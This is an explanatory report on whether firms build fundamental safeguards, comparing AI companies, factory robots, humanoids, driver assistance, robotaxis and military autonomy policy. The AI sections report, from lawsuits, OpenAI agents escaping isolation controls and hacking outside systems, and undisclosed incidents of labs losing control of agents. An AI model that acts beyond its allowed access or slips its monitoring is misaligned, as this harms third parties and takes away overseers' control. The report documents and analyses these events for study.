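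Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to verify that everyone was doing so, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Self-interested firms in the earlier worked example would want much the same thing.

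Two months later the companies got an agreement without such a rule. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models do not hack other systems.
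2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so it carries no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

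Outside auditing and board oversight could reveal a filter left off or an incident nobody noticed. But the accord lacks what the July appeal asked for, a common limit on development speed and a way to verify it. A company could meet all four requirements while developing models as fast as it liked. The government's separate arrangement for reviewing advanced models was not public in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

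### Testimony from insiders

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

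Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply is in some ways stronger evidence than the resignation, because he still worked at Anthropic and the admission did not help his employer. It also suggests that some safeguards are missing because nobody knows how to build them.

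David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment. The statement is a judgment based on public facts, so it adds little evidence about what happened inside Anthropic.

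People who resign in public are not a representative sample of AI workers. Employees who are content with their company's safety work rarely make news, and those who have doubts may keep quiet because they own shares or want another job in the industry. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements mainly help explain how people inside the companies reason about rivals. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger named a particular safeguard that Anthropic had refused to build.

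A New York Times investigation comes closer to that. According to Basu's summary, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This would support Sawyer's argument if the warnings proposed a workable fix and executives rejected it to save time or money. Vague warnings, or ones staff had no way to act on, would be much weaker evidence.

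### What the lawsuits allege

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

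The most specific allegation is California's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

None of this is a court finding. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. But a problem can be harmful even if every lab has it, and Sawyer's argument is about the whole industry.

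OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every training run or other use of models with tools. It has also acknowledged that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The harm fell on another company, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Once the attack gave it a reason to, OpenAI added much of the missing monitoring within weeks. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI had been unable to add it earlier, though it doesn't prove that anyone had rejected it because of its cost.

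The penalties might be small or very large. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a fine of that size would hardly affect it. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the same formula would give a fine of $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants the court to order the company to change its practices. Those orders could matter more than the fine because they would make voluntary protections mandatory.

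#### Wrongful-death suits

Other plaintiffs have more directly accused OpenAI of racing its competitors. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company cut planned safety testing for GPT-4o from months to about a week to launch before a Google product. They later alleged that OpenAI had also weakened the model's instructions on self-harm, replacing an instruction to refuse to discuss the subject with one to keep the conversation going. Plaintiffs in seven more suits filed in November 2025, four of them over deaths, made the same claim about shortened testing.

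OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections. A court would have to decide whether longer testing would have found the fault and whether different instructions would have changed what happened.

The people harmed in these cases were users, so the harm was not an externality. A company ought to have a commercial reason to protect its users, but a teenager in distress is badly placed to judge whether a chatbot is safe and leave if it isn't.

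#### Internal documents

Tobacco litigation eventually uncovered memos in which executives and lawyers discussed safer products and their drawbacks. Litigation and leaks have revealed less about safeguards at AI companies. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business brought out founders' emails and private notes, but these mostly concern money and control. In a leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The prospectus is evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger, but securities law also encourages companies to list every serious risk. California's investigators have presumably seen more than they have published, and a trial could bring out the records of rejected safeguards that are still missing.

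### Lobbying for and against rules

Sawyer's second statement was that businesses resist safeguards that outsiders try to impose, and AI companies have done so. In 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to automatically treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the planned AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

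Anthropic asked for amendments to that bill and, after getting many of them, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI published an explanation of how its practices align with the California and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

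The AI industry has also funded political groups on both sides of the regulation debate. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

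The AI industry does not resist every safeguard imposed on it, and its members disagree more openly than the cigarette companies did in the 1950s. But support for regulation is sometimes self-interested. A company that already publishes a safety framework has little to do to comply with a law that requires one, while a rival without one has to produce it. Philip Morris's competitors complained of a similar advantage when it backed federal regulation of tobacco.

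Companies fought SB 1047 harder than SB 53, perhaps partly because SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information. This fits the worked example, where firms preferred a common safety rule to paying for all the damage they caused. But the bills differed in other ways too, and legislators had learned from the veto of SB 1047 when they wrote SB 53.

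OpenAI has since called for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before going past agreed levels of capability, in a proposal summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, which is also why Anthropic no longer promises to do so. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would pass the check, and these details will determine whether the rule ever stops a company from going further.

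## Safety features in robots and automated cars

An ordinary factory robot has no concept of a human being, but it stops when someone opens the gate to its work area, and the worker at the gate cannot override this. Robots with this protection were already in use when Sawyer wrote that no robot had even the rudiments of the Three Laws. A gate switch is much simpler than Asimov's laws, but it is a fundamental safeguard, and robots that have one are the best evidence against Sawyer's statement that today's systems have no such safeguards.

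### Fences, switches and force limits

Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, and the arm may weigh more than an adult. Posch explained in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) that such an arm will swing through whatever is in its path unless designers add protection.

The oldest protection is a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate breaks a circuit and cuts power to the robot's motors. After the gate is closed, someone outside must press a reset button before the robot can restart, because a colleague may still be inside. Emergency-stop buttons also halt the robot, but only if a person reaches one in time.

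Technicians sometimes have to stand inside the fence to program a robot arm. They carry a control with a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while they hold the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. The arm also moves no faster than 25 centimetres a second while it is being programmed this way.

Fences take up floor space and keep people from working alongside the robot. One alternative is to measure how far away the nearest person is and stop the robot before they can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

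S = v × (r + t) + u × r + d + m

Here v is the person's walking speed, which engineers usually take as 1.6 metres a second, r is the time the system needs to react, and t is the time the robot then needs to stop. The robot's own speed is u, d is how far it travels while stopping, and m is a margin for outstretched arms and measurement error. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the distance is

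1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres

A slower robot can work closer to people, so the buyer gives up some output for the extra floor space.

The other option is to allow contact but limit its force. These robots are light and rounded, and they stop when their joints meet unexpected resistance. The limits vary by body part, and researchers set them near the point where pressure starts to hurt. For steady pressure on the forehead, the limit is 130 newtons, roughly the weight of 13 kilograms. Robots with such low force limits cannot lift or throw much, so car factories still put their heavy arms behind fences.

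### What followed the first deaths

On 25 January 1979, an automated storage system at a Ford plant in Michigan malfunctioned, and Robert Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand. A one-ton transfer vehicle, still running, crushed him from behind. No one found him for half an hour. The $10 million verdict that Sawyer mentioned in 2007 was against Litton Industries, which made the system and later settled. The lawsuit was against the manufacturer because American workers can rarely sue their own employer over an injury, which compensation insurance covers instead.

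The next two deaths Posch describes involved robots that already had safety barriers. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the power. He accidentally set the robot's arm moving, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal. He apparently thought the back of the robot was safe, and the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

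An interlock on a gate protects only people who use the gate, so factories added light beams and floor scanners that detect a person wherever they cross. Japan added rules for robots to its workplace safety law in 1983, the American robot industry published a safety standard in 1986, and the first edition of the international standard, ISO 10218, appeared in 1992. General Motors had put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, so the industry did not call for common safeguards at the outset. But it wrote the American standard itself, which does not fit the resistance that Sawyer described.

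Factory robots have safety features partly because injuries cost the employer money. Workers neither make nor buy the robots, so their injuries would be an external harm if the employer paid nothing for them. But an injury can raise the employer's insurance premiums, halt the production line, and lead to a fine, so the employer wants a safe robot. Posch adds that a fence costs little compared with the robot itself. Injuries are also easy to trace to a particular robot, whereas people harmed by software may never learn that a design choice was responsible.

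#### ISO 10218 today

The current edition, published in 2025, has two parts. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot itself. Part 2 is for the companies that install robots and covers the whole system, including the tool on the end of the arm and the fence around the robot. The new edition incorporates the previously separate guidance on force limits and shared workspaces, and adds requirements on security against hackers.

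It also treats working beside people as a feature of the application rather than the robot. An arm that is safe around people is no longer safe if the installer attaches a knife to it.

The standard is voluntary, but European law requires makers to show that their machines meet legal safety requirements. Following an officially recognised standard is the easiest way to do this.

### Why humanoids are different

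Most of these protections ultimately cut the robot's power. A robot bolted to the floor then stays in place, but a walking robot has to move constantly to keep its balance. Without power it falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a partial solution used in Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics. Digit has an emergency-stop button, a dedicated safety controller, and a stop that keeps power on while the robot slows down and removes it afterwards. The controller meets "performance level d", which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

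A controlled stop takes time, though. If a humanoid needed two seconds to sit down safely instead of 0.4 seconds to halt, the first term in the distance formula would rise from 0.8 to about 3.4 metres. The robot would have to begin reacting while a person walking towards it was still most of the way across a room. A controlled stop also doesn't work if the power fails.

heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* noted that safety standards existed for stationary robots but not for ones that have to balance. Agility proposed a new ISO standard to fill the gap, and a draft, ISO 25785-1, is in development. This is a fairly clear case of a manufacturer asking for safety rules near the outset, although Agility also benefits from helping to write the rules that its competitors will have to meet. The work is behind the market. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid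 Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that makers were within 18 months of taking humanoids out from behind their fences and that the standards were nowhere near ready.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, whether or not the standard is finished. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers humanoids. A maker without a recognised standard to follow must still show that its robot meets the law's general safety requirements, which will probably take longer and be easier to dispute. If a safety function relies on machine learning that changes its own behaviour, an outside body must assess it before sale. European law will therefore apply to humanoids before most people have encountered one, much as licensing applied to American reactors before the first private plant opened.

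#### Customers who want the fence gone

In September 2026 Agility announced the Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect nearby people, and stops or sits down to avoid collisions. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move.

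Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said customer demand was the reason. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and he said nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure, which would take up 30,000 square feet in total if he meant feet. Agility reports about $300 million in multiyear orders, against revenue of $1.8 million in 2025, so it has a lot to gain from making a robot that customers can use without barriers.

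The market is paying for a safeguard in the Digit 5, as Weld and Etzioni predicted in 1994 that it would have to, but customers are paying so that they can remove the fence around the robot. A fence protects the people outside it from any failure of the robot's software. The Digit 5 replaces it with sensors, software and a controlled stop. The Digit 5 could have much better built-in protection than the Digit 4 and still hurt more people, because more people will be within its reach.

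Experience so far cannot settle the question. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had injured nobody in that time, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an injury rate above about 3 in 65,000 hours. If 150 robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, that rate would mean about 28 injuries a year. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so their hours are very weak evidence of how the new model behaves around people. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics promises to measure how often its AI models fail and to monitor the robots in service. Those figures would be more useful than a demonstration, if Agility publishes them.

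### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against another humanoid maker, Figure AI, alleges almost exactly the behaviour that Sawyer described. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure rejected several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, then fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

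In the complaint, Gruendel alleges that impact tests on Figure's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Strength alone would not make the robot defective, since many fenced industrial arms could do the same damage. But Figure hopes to sell robots that work around people, so something must reliably protect those people from that force.

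Second, Gruendel says he prepared a detailed safety plan that investors saw before a funding round, and that executives "gutted" it once the round closed. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* also reports an allegation that managers blocked some protections because they would make the robot look less impressive to investors. If these claims are true, investors rewarded Figure both for promising safeguards and for demonstrating a robot that looked more impressive without them.

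A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would dispute his allegations in court. According to the complaint, he had received a raise and a positive review in July 2025, less than two months before his dismissal on 2 September. The complaint also says Figure told him at the time that the reason was a "change in business direction", according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*. The two explanations differ, but that would not prove that the robot was unsafe.

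No ruling on the suit has been widely reported, so its claims remain allegations. The suit matters more than the resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic because Gruendel says he proposed specific protections and can name who rejected them. A trial could reveal the proposals, their expected costs and the managers' replies, records that no AI company has yet had to produce.

### Driver assistance and the attention problem

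Cars with driver assistance steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver supervises, whereas driverless cars have nobody at the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The driver is supposed to handle anything Autopilot misses, so the most important safeguards are those that keep the driver watching the road.

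NHTSA, the American regulator, spent more than two years investigating that safeguard. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to. Those crashes killed 14 people. In another 111, drivers had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 the car left a slippery road.

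The companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), shows how inattentive the drivers were. Investigators could determine how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 134 metres in that time. In 82 percent of the crashes with braking data, the driver braked in the last second before the crash or not at all. The drivers had nonetheless passed Autopilot's attention checks.

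NHTSA concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on how drivers could use Autopilot. When a driver nudged the wheel, competitors' systems allowed it and then resumed steering, whereas Autopilot resisted and switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. The name "Autopilot" also suggests that the car drives itself.

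The investigators based these findings on what happened in the crashes they examined. The findings do not show that Teslas on Autopilot crash more often than other cars. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags inflate in only 18 percent of crashes that police record.

#### A fix that drivers can reverse

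In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. The fix was a software update, so it should have cost little per car. By April 2024, NHTSA had identified 20 more crashes in updated cars and opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update worked. Tesla had told the agency that owners must opt in to part of the fix and that drivers can easily reverse that part, so it is not a fundamental safeguard.

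NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered. It could not find any difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

Drivers still seem able to get around the monitoring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported a congressman's letter citing 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Videos cannot show how common this is. NHTSA has two further investigations open into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires an attentive driver. One concerns traffic violations and the other the system's performance in poor visibility.

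### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who had not bought a Tesla or agreed to its terms, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

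In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, the first verdict by a federal jury over such a crash. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, reported that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

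Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million.

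The plaintiffs named three safeguards that the car lacked:

- a geographic limit to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads like that one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade associations, argues that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's braking. Automatic braking for roadside obstacles might also have stopped the car for things that were not there, and another car could then have hit it from behind. The brief warns that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to claims over all the others they left out.

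The warning has some merit, because a Model S without Autopilot would have given the plaintiffs much less to sue over. But it treats Autopilot purely as a safety feature, when a system that steers well most of the time can also lead a driver to stop watching the road. The first two safeguards also already existed in a system General Motors had sold since 2017, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. That system was rare and expensive, so the brief is right that such safeguards were not the industry's custom, but a lack of available technology cannot explain why Tesla left them out.

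Another signatory of the brief represents American property and casualty insurers. Insurers sued in the 1980s to get airbags into cars, but their association is now arguing against a verdict over missing safeguards. Insurers sell liability cover to manufacturers as well as drivers, and very large punitive awards are hard to price, so they do not always support safety measures.

### Waymo's crash record

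Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Passengers cannot switch off the system that brakes for pedestrians, so it meets the definition of a fundamental safeguard. Waymo publishes enough data for outsiders to check how well the system works.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table shows their crash rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

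| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

People outside the car benefited too. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

Waymo counts the crashes of its own cars that it must report to NHTSA by law. The human benchmark comes from police records for passenger cars in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to match the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and raises the human injury rate because people do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

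The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo chose the method, which leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car helped cause them. Police records leave out the same kind of crash for human drivers, so the comparison is consistent, but it would miss a taxi that made a cyclist swerve into a kerb. The serious-injury figure compares about three Waymo crashes with an expected 58. That difference is convincing, but Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to say much about deaths alone, because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven.

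Insurance claims support the main result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of new cars with modern safety equipment. Older cars in the comparison group therefore do not explain most of the advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the types of crashes driverless cars have, not how often they crash, and reports a pattern consistent with Waymo's finding of large reductions at intersections.

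A good average safety record can hide a specific failure. Waymo cars repeatedly broke the rules for passing school buses, and Waymo updated its software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*.

### Does liability explain the difference?

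The jury in Benavides v. Tesla put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, McGee, so Tesla owed only a third of the compensation. A driverless operator such as Waymo has no driver to share the blame, and might have owed all of it for the same crash. Punitive damages raised Tesla's total to $243 million in this case, but that is only about a day's revenue for the company.

A company that operates driverless cars can also lose its permit. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. GM stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Losing a business costs far more than a verdict, and GM lost this one over an injury to someone who wasn't a customer.

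Other carmakers faced the same courts as Tesla but built stronger driver monitoring, so liability cannot be the whole explanation. Tesla's weaker monitoring probably had more to do with what it was selling. Owners dislike warnings that interrupt them, as they disliked the seat-belt interlock of 1974, and a car that needs constant attention is hard to market as self-driving. Waymo's passengers, by contrast, gain nothing from a less cautious taxi unless it is faster or cheaper.

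Waymo and Tesla also use different technology. Waymo owns its fleet, keeps to areas it has mapped, and can afford expensive laser sensors because each taxi earns money all day. It would therefore keep some of its safety record even if the law changed. Nobody can yet compare the two companies' crash rates fairly, because Tesla's data are incomplete and Tesla owners drive on different roads from Waymo's taxis.

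On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab will be a better test of the economic models of liability. If liability matters as much as they suggest, Tesla should build more protection into the Cybercab than it built into Autopilot, because a jury will not be able to assign two-thirds of the responsibility for a crash to a driver.

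## Safeguards in military AI and autonomous weapons

A jury ordered Tesla to pay damages over bystanders its car hit. Foreign civilians have almost no chance of winning damages from the American military, because US law bars most claims over combat and over injuries abroad, and it often protects the weapon's manufacturer too. Armed forces therefore bear little of the harm their weapons do to civilians, but a weapon that escapes its operator's control can kill their own troops. If incentives decide which safeguards get built, armed forces would be expected to invest heavily in control and much less in protecting civilians. Sawyer's claim that military funders do not want safeguards would then be about half right.

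### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to the tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target.

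Developers must design both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If they later change the software, they must test again to check that the critical safety features still work.

A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. A built-in time or area limit could be a fundamental safeguard if the crew cannot remove it.

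Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

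The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers the review and its checklist but not the directive's separate rules on testing, so the weapon should still be tested, although fewer senior people would look at the results.

#### What it does not require

The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons or forbid them from targeting people. It also does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appears in the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a drone into a valley for an hour has exercised judgment in this sense, even if the drone then selects its own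 targets.

The 2023 revision again left "appropriate" undefined, as the Arms Control Association noted at the time. The American government had defended the lack of a definition in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That is a fair point about a ship facing a salvo of missiles, whose crew would not have time to approve every shot, but without a definition it is hard to show that a weapon has failed the standard.

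The directive requires developers to minimise failures and defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Pentagon asked for nuclear safety on similar terms in 1984, and the services could then reject a safeguard that interfered with operations.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines and cyber weapons. Others must meet its design and testing rules but are exempt from the senior review. The most important of these shoot at objects such as missiles and aircraft, under an operator's supervision, to defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack.

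#### Has any weapon been through the review?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the directive's senior review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or every such weapon had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, while CSIS called the review incredibly rigorous. Both may be right, because even a rigorous review provides no protection if no weapon has to undergo it.

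The public record has not improved much since. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress now gets more information through a fiscal 2025 law that requires annual reports on which of these weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, and a fiscal 2026 law that requires notice of any waiver. Lawmakers can also see some of the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare.

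### Patriot and the need for control

Commanders have a strong reason of their own to want control over automated weapons, which can kill friendly forces by mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. Soon afterwards an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar was tracking him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar.

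On 2 April a Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, described the events in *Army of None* (2018). The crew's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

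The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that, with about 41,000 allied flights, Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Over two million observations, even a very reliable system that made one fatal error per million would make two.

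Supervisors could already stop Patriot, but this safeguard was not enough because they lacked the time, and sometimes the understanding, to use it well. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The military needed no outside pressure to see the problem, since the victims were its own pilots and those of its closest ally. Yet Patriot's main job, defending bases and troops against missiles and aircraft, appears to fall within the exemption from senior review.

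### Attempts to build in ethical limits

Patriot's designers wanted a weapon that hit only enemies. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to go further by designing one that would not carry out an unlawful attack. The US Army funded the work, which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

#### The ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" is a program that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It holds two lists of rules, based on the laws of war and the orders for the mission. One list contains obligations, such as attacking a certain enemy force, and the other contains prohibitions, such as firing on a cemetery. The governor withholds permission unless

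- at least one obligation calls for lethal force, and
- no prohibition forbids it.

If an attack passes, the governor estimates the harm that different weapons and aiming points would do to civilians and protected buildings. It looks for a combination whose expected harm is acceptable given the target's military value, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

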